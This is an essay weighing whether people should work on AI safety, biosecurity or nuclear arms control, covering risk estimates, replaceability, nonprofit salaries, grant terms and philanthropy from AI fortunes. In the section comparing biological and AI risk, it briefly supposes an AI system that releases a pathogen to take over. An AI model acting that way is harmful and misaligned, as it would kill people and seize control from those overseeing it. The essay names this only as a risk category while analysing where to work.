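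She thought a move would best suit people who were dissatisfied because they couldn't see clearly how their AI work would lead to any real benefit, people trained in engineering or the hard sciences, and people who liked technical problems with quick feedback but weren't suited to machine learning. She thought a background in biology would help less than people assume.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *JulianHazell's quick takes*, Hazell was confident that generalists looking for their next job should at least strongly consider biosecurity, though he hadn't thought about it much. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* argues that biosecurity has money and a clear plan but lacks entrepreneurial people who can run a big project on their own. It recommends that the next three to five such people who are undecided choose biosecurity over AI.

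Assuming that 1,100 people work in AI safety and that biosecurity is three times as tractable, the model's best division requires 84 people to move from AI safety to biosecurity. If the two fields are equally tractable, 67 should move the other way. A recommendation about the next five people is easier to defend, because it assumes only that biosecurity is somewhat short of people today, and it can be reconsidered once those five have started.

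These endorsements aren't independent evidence about the size of the risk. Cotra says that biosecurity is outside her expertise. She took her figure for biological risk from a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, and she suggested that people interested in switching apply to work with that team. Snyder-Beattie knows the subject much better than most people debating it, but anyone who runs a programme has some reason to think it important.

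### How tractable biology is

Much of the case depends on tractability. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* cites the most optimistic estimate, that protective equipment, hardened buildings, detection and medical countermeasures could together remove almost 95 percent of the existential risk from biology. That estimate is for the whole programme once it is in place, and doesn't cover how much one more person would add or how likely governments and donors are to pay for all of it.

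Lewis is more cautious in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an older and longer analysis for 80,000 Hours. Lewis saw several ways to reduce the risk bit by bit but expected no "silver bullets", because the danger has so many different sources.

Forecasts give some support to the optimists. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if language models passed certain tests of biological skill. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, they also thought that measures including safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk nearly back to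 its original level.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than anything that threatens humanity's survival, and screening might do much less against a government's weapons programme than against an amateur. Some of the work also belongs to both AI and biosecurity. A biosecurity nonprofit might design the screening rules, while a frontier AI company has to build the safeguards into its own models.

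### Objections from AI timelines and AI's reach

If AI that far exceeds human ability arrives within a few years, biological risks may matter only for a short time. A well-controlled system could develop countermeasures to any pathogen, and an uncontrolled one could kill everyone first. Suppose biology poses an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, or about 2 percent over 20 years. If AI ended that danger after five years, the total would be only about 0.5 percent. Assuming work on both risks is equally tractable, the best split would then rise from 12.5 people on AI for each person on biology to 50.

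Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked Cotra whether her figures allowed for this. She replied that Snyder-Beattie also expects such AI soon and that the estimate of 1 to 3 percent already accounts for it. If so, cutting the biological figure again because of short timelines would count them twice.

AI may also make those few years more dangerous. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* criticises the idea of hurrying to build superintelligence as protection against engineered plagues, on the grounds that AI will first speed up the research that makes such plagues possible. In the example above, if AI quadrupled the annual risk during the five years, the total risk would return to about 2 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected language models to reach the worrying skill levels no earlier than 2030, but later tests with SecureBio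 indicated that models had already reached some of them.

*Longtermists should work on AI* takes the argument about AI's reach furthest, claiming that no career is neutral with respect to AI because AI will shape how every other problem turns out. It also argues that AI work needs such varied skills that even most people with a biology background should choose it if they care mainly about the long-term future. But AI's influence on pandemics doesn't by itself show that a biologist can do more about pandemics by working on AI. For example, if AI makes pathogens easier to design, stockpiles of masks also become more valuable.

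Lifland also objected that the risk of extinction leaves out much of what depends on AI, and this objection is harder to answer. If counting power grabs and the quality of humanity's future doubled the stakes of AI, the best ratio of people in AI safety to people in biosecurity would be 25 to 1 if the two fields were equally tractable, and about 8 to 1 if biosecurity were three times as tractable. With 1,100 people in AI safety, an entrant would do more good there in either case. Cotra agreed that someone who cares about these outcomes and is well suited to working on them has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. She added that most generalists in AI safety work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which she thought were directly comparable with biosecurity.

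Her comparison may even favour AI slightly. She guesses that the biological figure includes people who use AI to make a weapon but excludes an AI that releases a pathogen to take over. Masks and clean air would help in that case too, so some biosecurity work also reduces the risk from AI.

### Doubts about existential risk from biology

The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubted the existential risk from biology, told Cotra that he had struggled to get anyone to say exactly what they feared. If the true risk were 0.1 percent and the two problems were equally tractable, the best ratio of people working on AI to people working on biosecurity would be 250 to 1. By this measure, biosecurity would already have far more people than it needed.

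The historical record gives some support to sceptics of AI biorisk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. If knowledge were the main obstacle, we might expect attacks to become more common as more people acquired it. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on people with decades of laboratory experience, who emphasise other obstacles, such as access to facilities and practical skill. Their experience suggests that chatbots alone won't produce many successful attackers, though the piece accepts that AI lowers some barriers.

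This is good evidence about lone attackers and small groups. It is weaker evidence about governments, which can hire experts and build laboratories, or about organisms that nobody has made yet. In his reply to Thorstad, Snyder-Beattie gave the example of mirror life, bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Such bacteria could probably evade many immune defences and natural predators, and might spread through soil, water and air. We can't estimate how likely that is from past attacks or near misses, but the example does provide the specific mechanism Thorstad had asked for.

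Sympathetic organisations also disagree about the size of the risk. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next 100 years at no more than about 1 in 100, the bottom of Cotra's range. The disagreement is harder to resolve because specialists avoid describing the most dangerous possibilities in public in case someone acts on them. Newcomers therefore hear a vaguer case for biology than for AI. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* suggests this as one reason so many effective altruists choose AI, along with the shortage of good routes into work on worst-case pandemics.

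### AI jobs that don't reduce risk from AI

In the model, everyone drawn toward AI works on safety, but few people at the frontier companies do. Mentat reports an estimate that the 373 safety staff at the four companies were 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat also notes that nobody has defined what the figure measures. The 2025 headcount lists 25 safety and governance staff at OpenAI, while Olson's estimate is about 200, so the true share could be well above or below 3.4 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that recent growth in AI companies' job openings was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. Few of those jobs are likely to have much to do with catastrophic risk.

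If 1,100 people work in AI safety and the two fields are equally tractable, a safety researcher reduces risk about 1.8 times as much as someone in biosecurity. A person who leaves biosecurity for an AI company therefore reduces total risk only if she has at least a 55 percent chance of ending up in safety work. If her chance were the average employee's 3.4 percent, her move would do much more harm than good. Someone who cares about pandemics would presumably look for a safety job, so her chance is much higher than that. But companies reorganise, and an employee whose shares are still vesting may accept a transfer to a product team even if she would have turned down the same job as a new recruit.

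In the first row of the earlier table, 65 people left biosecurity for AI because of the pull, which did as much harm as losing 3 percent of everyone in both fields. If only 3.4 percent of those 65 worked on safety after moving, AI safety would gain two people and the harm would be equivalent to losing about 7 percent of everyone in both fields.

It could be worse still if the others helped build dangerous systems sooner. People inside AI companies disagree about this. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable believes the job reduces existential risk on balance, but sees about a 25 percent chance that it is a terrible mistake.

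### Replacing someone nearly as good

A new employee adds a whole person's work to a field only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty. If an AI safety organisation would have hired someone almost as good, she adds the difference between her work and theirs, plus whatever the other candidate does instead.

Suppose our graduate would do a job in AI safety 10 percent better than the runner-up, who leaves the field for ordinary software work if she takes it. Even if one safety researcher is worth 1.8 people in biosecurity, her taking the job adds only as much as about 0.2 of a person in biosecurity. She would do more than five times as much good by taking a job at a biosecurity nonprofit that would otherwise go unfilled. The comparison is closer if the runner-up finds another safety job, and closer still if that job would otherwise have gone unfilled.

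This matters most for junior researchers. The organisation with 670 applicants for one job surely had several good ones, and AI safety research fellowships will probably produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, well above the number of people who worked in the entire field in 2025. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are much harder to replace, and so are heads of operations who understand AI safety. When one of them leaves, the organisation may have to turn down new projects or hire fewer juniors.

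Some fields can replace the people they lose to AI more easily than others. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says that people are now biosecurity's main constraint, so a capable organiser who goes into AI may leave a project without a leader. Arms control has more willing applicants than posts. When a junior nuclear analyst leaves for AI safety, her think tank can probably fill the post within weeks, and the field loses little unless she was exceptional. A cut to the think tank's grant would do more damage than a slow, steady loss of staff.

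### Skills and the theory of misallocated talent

In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue that some economies stagnate while others grow because able people choose the work that rewards them most, which isn't always the work that does most for everyone else. In many societies, the best-paid careers have been in collecting taxes, taking bribes or fighting over existing wealth, so people who might have invented things did those jobs instead.

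In their account, a sector attracts talent when its market is large, when one person can apply her ability to a lot of output, and when she can keep much of what she produces. For example, they say a gifted all-round athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player, because tennis has many more paying spectators. Frontier AI companies have all three features. An improvement to a model reaches every customer at once, and employees who own shares keep part of the gain. An epidemiologist can investigate only so many outbreaks, and her salary is the same whether or not she prevents an epidemic.

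Murphy and colleagues then describe an economy with two sectors, each of which improves only as fast as its ablest entrepreneur can improve it. Society would do best with the most able person in one sector and the second most able in the other. Instead, both choose the sector where talent earns more, as does everyone else of similar ability. The second most able person adds nothing to progress there, because the most able person already determines how fast the sector improves, while the other sector's best entrepreneur is much less able. They argue that such crowding is inefficient under many other assumptions too, and would be efficient only by coincidence.

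Murphy and colleagues name two things that make the pull toward AI less harmful. First, able people may be more productive when they work near each other, as AI researchers in San Francisco probably are. But the paper gives no reason to expect that the best-paid sector would gain the most from this, or would need so many people to get the benefit. Second, comparative advantage limits the harm, because when people are much better at some kinds of work than at others, it takes a larger difference in pay to draw them into the wrong field.

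They also found that countries with a larger share of students in engineering grew faster, and those with a larger share in law grew more slowly. This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, and economies that are already stagnating may draw more people into law. The theory also can't be used to determine which sector should have more people. It explains how AI could attract too much talent, but if AI is dangerous enough, AI companies' pay could also draw people to where safety work matters most.

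The earlier model can account for comparative advantage by multiplying each field's value by how productive a person would be in it. With 1,100 people in AI safety and equal tractability, a virologist should choose biosecurity if she would be at least 1.8 times as productive there. She probably would be if her alternative were organising AI safety events or writing about chip exports, but she might not be if it were testing an AI company's models for dangerous biological knowledge, which would use much of her training. 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy* ranks biology below AI overall but says it can easily be the best choice for someone with a comparative advantage, such as a background in medicine.

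If a machine-learning researcher would be five times as productive in AI safety as in biosecurity, the calculation instead favors staying in AI safety at every headcount in the earlier table, even if biology is three times as tractable. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* likewise lists machine learning, communications and diplomacy among the skills AI work most lacks.

Generalists have no such advantage keeping them in one field. They can run an office or a research programme about equally well in either field, so differences in pay and prestige can easily move them, and so can an argument like Cotra's. The engineers among them are her clearest candidates for a move to biosecurity. A mechanical engineer who now writes AI policy memos could be designing respirators instead. She is trained for that work, and biosecurity has few other applicants for it.

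## What employers and funders can change

Employers in biosecurity and nuclear policy can compete with AI employers by paying more, offering more secure jobs or making the work better respected. Biosecurity has a growing budget but too few people who can run projects, while arms control has willing applicants but little money to hire them.

### Higher salaries

Raising the salaries of 200 junior posts by $40,000 each would cost $8 million a year. American employers also pay Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65 percent, which would add about $600,000. The table compares the $8 million with current philanthropic budgets, assuming all 200 posts are in one field.

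| Budget | Amount | Raises as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, 2026 so far | over $150 million | about 5% |
| All philanthropy for nuclear risk reduction, per year | $40–50 million | 16–20% |
| First open round of the nuclear donors' consortium | $5.44 million | 147% |

Coefficient Giving could easily afford the raises in biosecurity. In nuclear policy, the raises would cost more than the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers gave in total to the 12 winners of its first open call, which drew nearly 500 applications (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

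The raise would increase a research associate's salary at the Federation of American Scientists from $65,000 to about $105,000. A $200,000 starting salary at OpenAI would then be 1.9 times as much, down from 3.1 times. The raise could easily win over someone whose other offer was $120,000 from a consulting firm, but not someone willing to give up no more than a third of the OpenAI salary, who would want about $133,000.

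The full cost would be higher, because employers would have to raise other salaries too. With an extra $40,000, SecureBio's operations associate would start at $120,000, $10,000 more than the minimum for its genomic scientist, a job that requires a doctorate.

The same $8 million could instead create about 53 new posts, at the $150,000 per employee assumed earlier. The raises are the better use of the money only if hiring better people and keeping them longer makes the work of those 200 employees at least a quarter more valuable. In arms control, where a think tank can fill a new post within weeks, more posts would probably do more good. In biosecurity, raises make sense for the jobs that employers struggle to fill. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, 2026) describes jobs that seem to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and raises would achieve less for jobs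 like these.

AI safety nonprofits can also respond by raising pay. *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* proposes that effective-altruist employers use a common pay formula, or that grantmakers set salaries across a whole field. If competing American employers agreed to fix pay, they would probably break antitrust law, even if they were all charities. But a funder that supports both AI safety and work on other catastrophic risks can decide on its own which field's raises to fund first.

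### Longer grants

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, which draws on interviews with senior people who work on checking AI systems, argues that a job with only a year's funding excludes most people with a family and a mortgage. It recommends at least two years of funding, noting that even startups usually raise enough money for 18 to 24 months. It accepts that a six-month project can suit someone at the start of a career. But short grants still hurt beginners indirectly by driving away the experienced managers who would have trained them.

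A funder that can support 12 projects at a time can offer one-year or two-year grants at the same annual cost. With two-year grants, it has room for only six new projects a year instead of 12, and it may have to support a failing project for longer. It can review projects after six and twelve months, but a review that can end the grant also makes the job less secure. Guaranteeing several months' pay after a failed review would restore some of that security.

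AI organisations already get longer grants. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The average award in the nuclear consortium's first round was about $453,000, enough to employ three people for one year or one person for three years.

A long grant also doesn't help if the funder then leaves the field. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees thought nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the fields the MacArthur Foundation was leaving, partly because it had so few other funders. Nuclear employers therefore need more donors as well as longer commitments from current ones.

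### Fellowships and loan repayment

When a funder pays for a fellowship, the host organisation gets an inexpensive worker and the fellow gets experience that later employers recognise. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, lists a 2024 grant of $6.53 million from Coefficient Giving to the Council on Strategic Risks for biosecurity fellowships, policy work and general operations. Coefficient Giving also offers money to people who want to move into biosecurity but have no project in mind.

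Fifty one-year fellowships at $100,000 each, including benefits and training, would cost $5 million. If only 20 suitable jobs opened at the end of the year, the other 30 fellows would have to look elsewhere, and some would take their new skills to AI employers. Funders can reduce this risk by giving priority to hosts that promise to keep successful fellows.

AI companies fund fellowships too. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the nonprofits use AI (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Coefficient Giving has granted about the same amount to all of biosecurity this year.

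Loan repayment costs less than a general raise because it goes only to people with debts. US federal agencies may repay up to $10,000 of an employee's student loans a year, and up to $60,000 in total, if the employee agrees to stay at least three years. Offering the same to 200 junior nonprofit staff would cost at most $2 million a year, a quarter as much as the raises.

Employer loan repayment overlaps with Public Service Loan Forgiveness. If an employee stays in public service for the full ten years, her employer's early repayments may mostly save the government money. Repayment is worth more to someone who might leave before then, as many early-career people will. It doesn't help graduates who avoided borrowing by choosing a cheaper degree, even if they have no savings.

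### Special pay scales in government

Governments can pay a supplement to scarce specialists without raising everyone's salary, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with its technical allowance. Giving 50 virologists and microbiologists at the UK Health Security Agency £45,000 each a year would cost £2.25 million annually before employer taxes, and would bring their pay close to what the institute offers. A team leader who received the allowance might then earn more than her manager, so ministers would have to accept some resentment or pay for more raises.

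Donors can't easily raise pay at the CDC, because American law generally forbids private organisations from topping up a federal employee's salary. A university or nonprofit can lend a specialist to an agency and keep paying her, but such loans are temporary. A lasting raise would have to come from the government, through its special salary rates.

Pay supplements that depend on outside job offers also favour people whom AI companies want to hire. A virologist who can test AI models would qualify before an epidemiologist who investigates measles, even if the epidemiologist did more to prevent a pandemic.

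### Prizes, career advice and prominent hires

Prizes are cheap, but they raise a field's standing only if people respect the judges, and they usually go to people with established careers. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave its first $50,000 award to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis and had died in 1998. A prize for people in their first five years of work could reach them while they were still choosing a field. Judges would have to reward something they can assess that early, such as a better method for finding pathogens in wastewater.

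Career advice may do more, since many people in effective altruism say 80,000 Hours influenced them. Three advisers for a separate biosecurity and nuclear service would cost about $450,000 a year, at the same assumed $150,000 each. The money may be available, since Coefficient Giving planned to nearly triple its funding for effective giving and careers in 2026. But a service that encourages hundreds of people to apply for a few dozen jobs would disappoint most of them. Its advisers would need to know what employers plan to hire for, and to tell some people to choose another field.

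Prominent hires help most in recruiting people who already admire them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), whose president is Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the US Army, has brought former senior officials together in a task force on nuclear proliferation (NTI 2026). A graduate who wants to work at the Pentagon could benefit greatly from these connections, but a famous scientist would probably impress a virologist more.

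Growth can also make an employer more attractive. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, so a new researcher there has many more colleagues to learn from. But the team tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, so its success may raise the prestige of AI work within biosecurity more than the prestige of stockpiling masks.

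*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs* recommends offering people jobs they can be proud of, with a stated budget, staff to manage and a prominent publication. Junior staff might instead be offered named authorship and the chance to brief officials. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if managers give them real responsibility.

### The dispute over nonprofit pay

Supporters of higher pay worry that low salaries exclude some people. *Considerations on Compensation*, by a software engineer who donates to long-term causes, argues that many people who already share a nonprofit's aims can't afford a home near the office, or children, on its salaries. A pay cut also leaves them with less money if their circumstances change, and years at a nonprofit may make it harder to return to a technology company. People whose parents can help with the rent can take these risks more easily.

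Some critics doubt that higher pay attracts many more people. One person who has hired for an effective-altruist organisation guessed that doubling salaries there would add only about 10 percent to the available staff. Suppose ten employees each earn $100,000 and do work worth $1 million a year. Doubling pay to attract an eleventh would cost an extra $1.2 million a year, more than the new employee's work is worth. If a 20 percent raise were enough, it would cost only an extra $320,000, well below the value of that work. The case for a raise depends on how many people it attracts, which employers rarely measure.

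Critics also fear that higher pay attracts less committed people, who may show worse judgement when nobody is checking. A researcher drawn by the salary might study whatever interests her most and, if she becomes a manager, hire others like her. Supporters reply that accepting low pay is a poor test of judgement. Plenty of people would take a modest charity salary without caring much which risk the charity reduces, and some careful, committed people need higher pay to support their children. Employers can test judgement more directly with trial tasks. But applicants can learn what an interviewer wants to hear, so some critics still see a pay cut as useful evidence of commitment that is harder to fake.

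abrahamrowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, describes a "lowering of the bar" when money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed in fraud, poured into effective altruism. The essay also mentions recent offers of very well-paid jobs that were supposed to be impactful but had no clear benefit for the world. This is a good reason for funders to be selective about projects. It is a weaker objection to paying well for work that clearly needs doing.

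*Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* describes a different problem, "job lock". When one charity pays much more than others, its employees may stay even if they think they could do more good elsewhere. The author would like all nonprofits to pay more, which would avoid the problem.

Donors may also object to high pay. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* argues that universities and mission-driven laboratories should support researchers at every level rather than join a pay race with technology companies. *Considerations on Compensation* expects most funders of long-term work to accept market salaries, but concedes that high pay could put off some new donors. American charities must also be able to show that their pay is reasonable, usually by documenting pay for comparable jobs. Objecting would be awkward for funders that pay high salaries themselves. *On Meeting the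 Legitimate Needs* reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid its senior programme officers $250,000 to $400,000.

*NGOs should account for this in cost-effectiveness calculations* treats the pay that charity staff give up as a donation. On that view, if the 200 junior employees in the costing could each earn $40,000 more elsewhere, together they already donate $8 million a year to their employers. A charity may look cheap to its donors because its staff accept less than they could earn elsewhere.

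The pay experiments suggest that employers with many applicants can raise pay without losing commitment if they screen carefully. They also suggest that advertising unusually high earnings for an unfamiliar job, as in Uganda, can deter the most public-spirited people. Much of the dispute, however, concerns salaries far above those of junior arms control staff. One critic who worried about pay of $150,000 or more had no objection to $80,000, which is still well above what the Federation of American Scientists pays its associate.

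### AI fortunes as a counterweight

The wealth that makes AI careers attractive could also fund work on other risks. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. They own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the same price.

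The company also matches employees' gifts of shares, and about half the staff take part. Canelakes reports that longer-serving employees get three matching shares for each one they pledge, while newer employees get one. *TechCrunch* estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with some $53 billion in shares at a price of $95 each.

A small part of this money could make a large difference to the smaller fields. A $200 million endowment, less than 0.2 percent of the founders' pledge, would fund the 200 raises indefinitely if it paid out 4 percent a year. One percent of the pledge, $1.12 billion, would fund philanthropic work on nuclear risk for about 25 years at the current rate.

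Very little of the charitable money expected from Anthropic's IPO can be given yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The main restrictions last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the founders, although they could end sooner depending on when the company reports its results. Many gifts may then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities. No law requires these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

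The founders can also change their minds about their pledges, which Anthropic's share-sale filing calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They haven't decided when to give or to whom. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable either. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund might address, but doesn't commit the fund to any particular cause.

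Canelakes lists no gifts specifically for biosecurity or nuclear risk. The listed gifts include $200 million for work on AI and the labour market, the $150 million for Claude Corps and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Employees may have given privately to biosecurity or arms control, so the total for these fields is unknown, but neither can count on a large share of the new money.

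AI wealth could widen the pay gap between fields. In *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA*, Anschell (2026) thinks money for effective-altruist causes is more likely to grow more than eightfold between 2025 and 2028 than to fail to double. Anschell expects AI safety to gain more than animal welfare, and donors who made their money in AI may well favour it over nuclear policy too. If they do, AI safety groups will be able to raise salaries again while arms-control groups cannot.

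Donors also need people to choose and oversee grants. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* says that AI safety has plenty of money but too few grantmakers. Biosecurity and nuclear policy would also have too few grantmakers if a billion dollars arrived at once, and the people best able to distribute it would often be those already running projects in those fields.

### Earning to give or working directly

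Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Our virologist could do this by accepting her $300,000 offer from Anthropic. After tax and living costs, she would have $129,000 of her salary left each year. If she saved $40,000 of that, the same amount she could save at SecureBio, she could donate $89,000. If she also donated $37,500 of shares a year, a quarter of what vests, and the company matched them one for one, the donations would total $164,000 a year, before any tax savings from her gifts.

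At $150,000 per employee, her donation would pay for about 1.1 people in arms control. If a think tank could otherwise hire someone nearly as good as her, taking the job herself might add only a tenth of a person's work, and she would do more for arms control by donating.

In biosecurity, her work may be worth more than her donation. Her $164,000 would add about a tenth of a percent to Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants this year, while a project without a leader may not happen unless someone like her takes the job. One person who had hired for effective-altruist organisations would typically prefer a good junior or supporting employee to another donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. Others found this hard to believe, because an organisation that valued employees so highly ought to offer them much higher salaries.

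New donors would also reduce the value of her gifts. If the founders gave biosecurity 1 percent of their pledge over ten years, that would add $112 million a year to the $150 million it gets from Coefficient Giving. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do about 57 percent as much good as before. This doesn't apply to causes that new donors ignore, as a commenter pointed out to Anschell, so earning to give may remain worthwhile for arms control after it stops making sense for AI safety.

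Testing Anthropic's models for dangerous biological knowledge would add to the good her donations do, but helping to make the models more capable could do more harm than her donations do good. She may also give less than she intended as her spending rises.

People who joined Anthropic early can afford to give much more. An early employee who donates $2 million of shares and gets the three-for-one match directs $8 million to charity, enough to pay for the 200 raises for a year. The virologist, who earns $164,000 a year, would have to donate their whole salary for almost 49 years to give as much.
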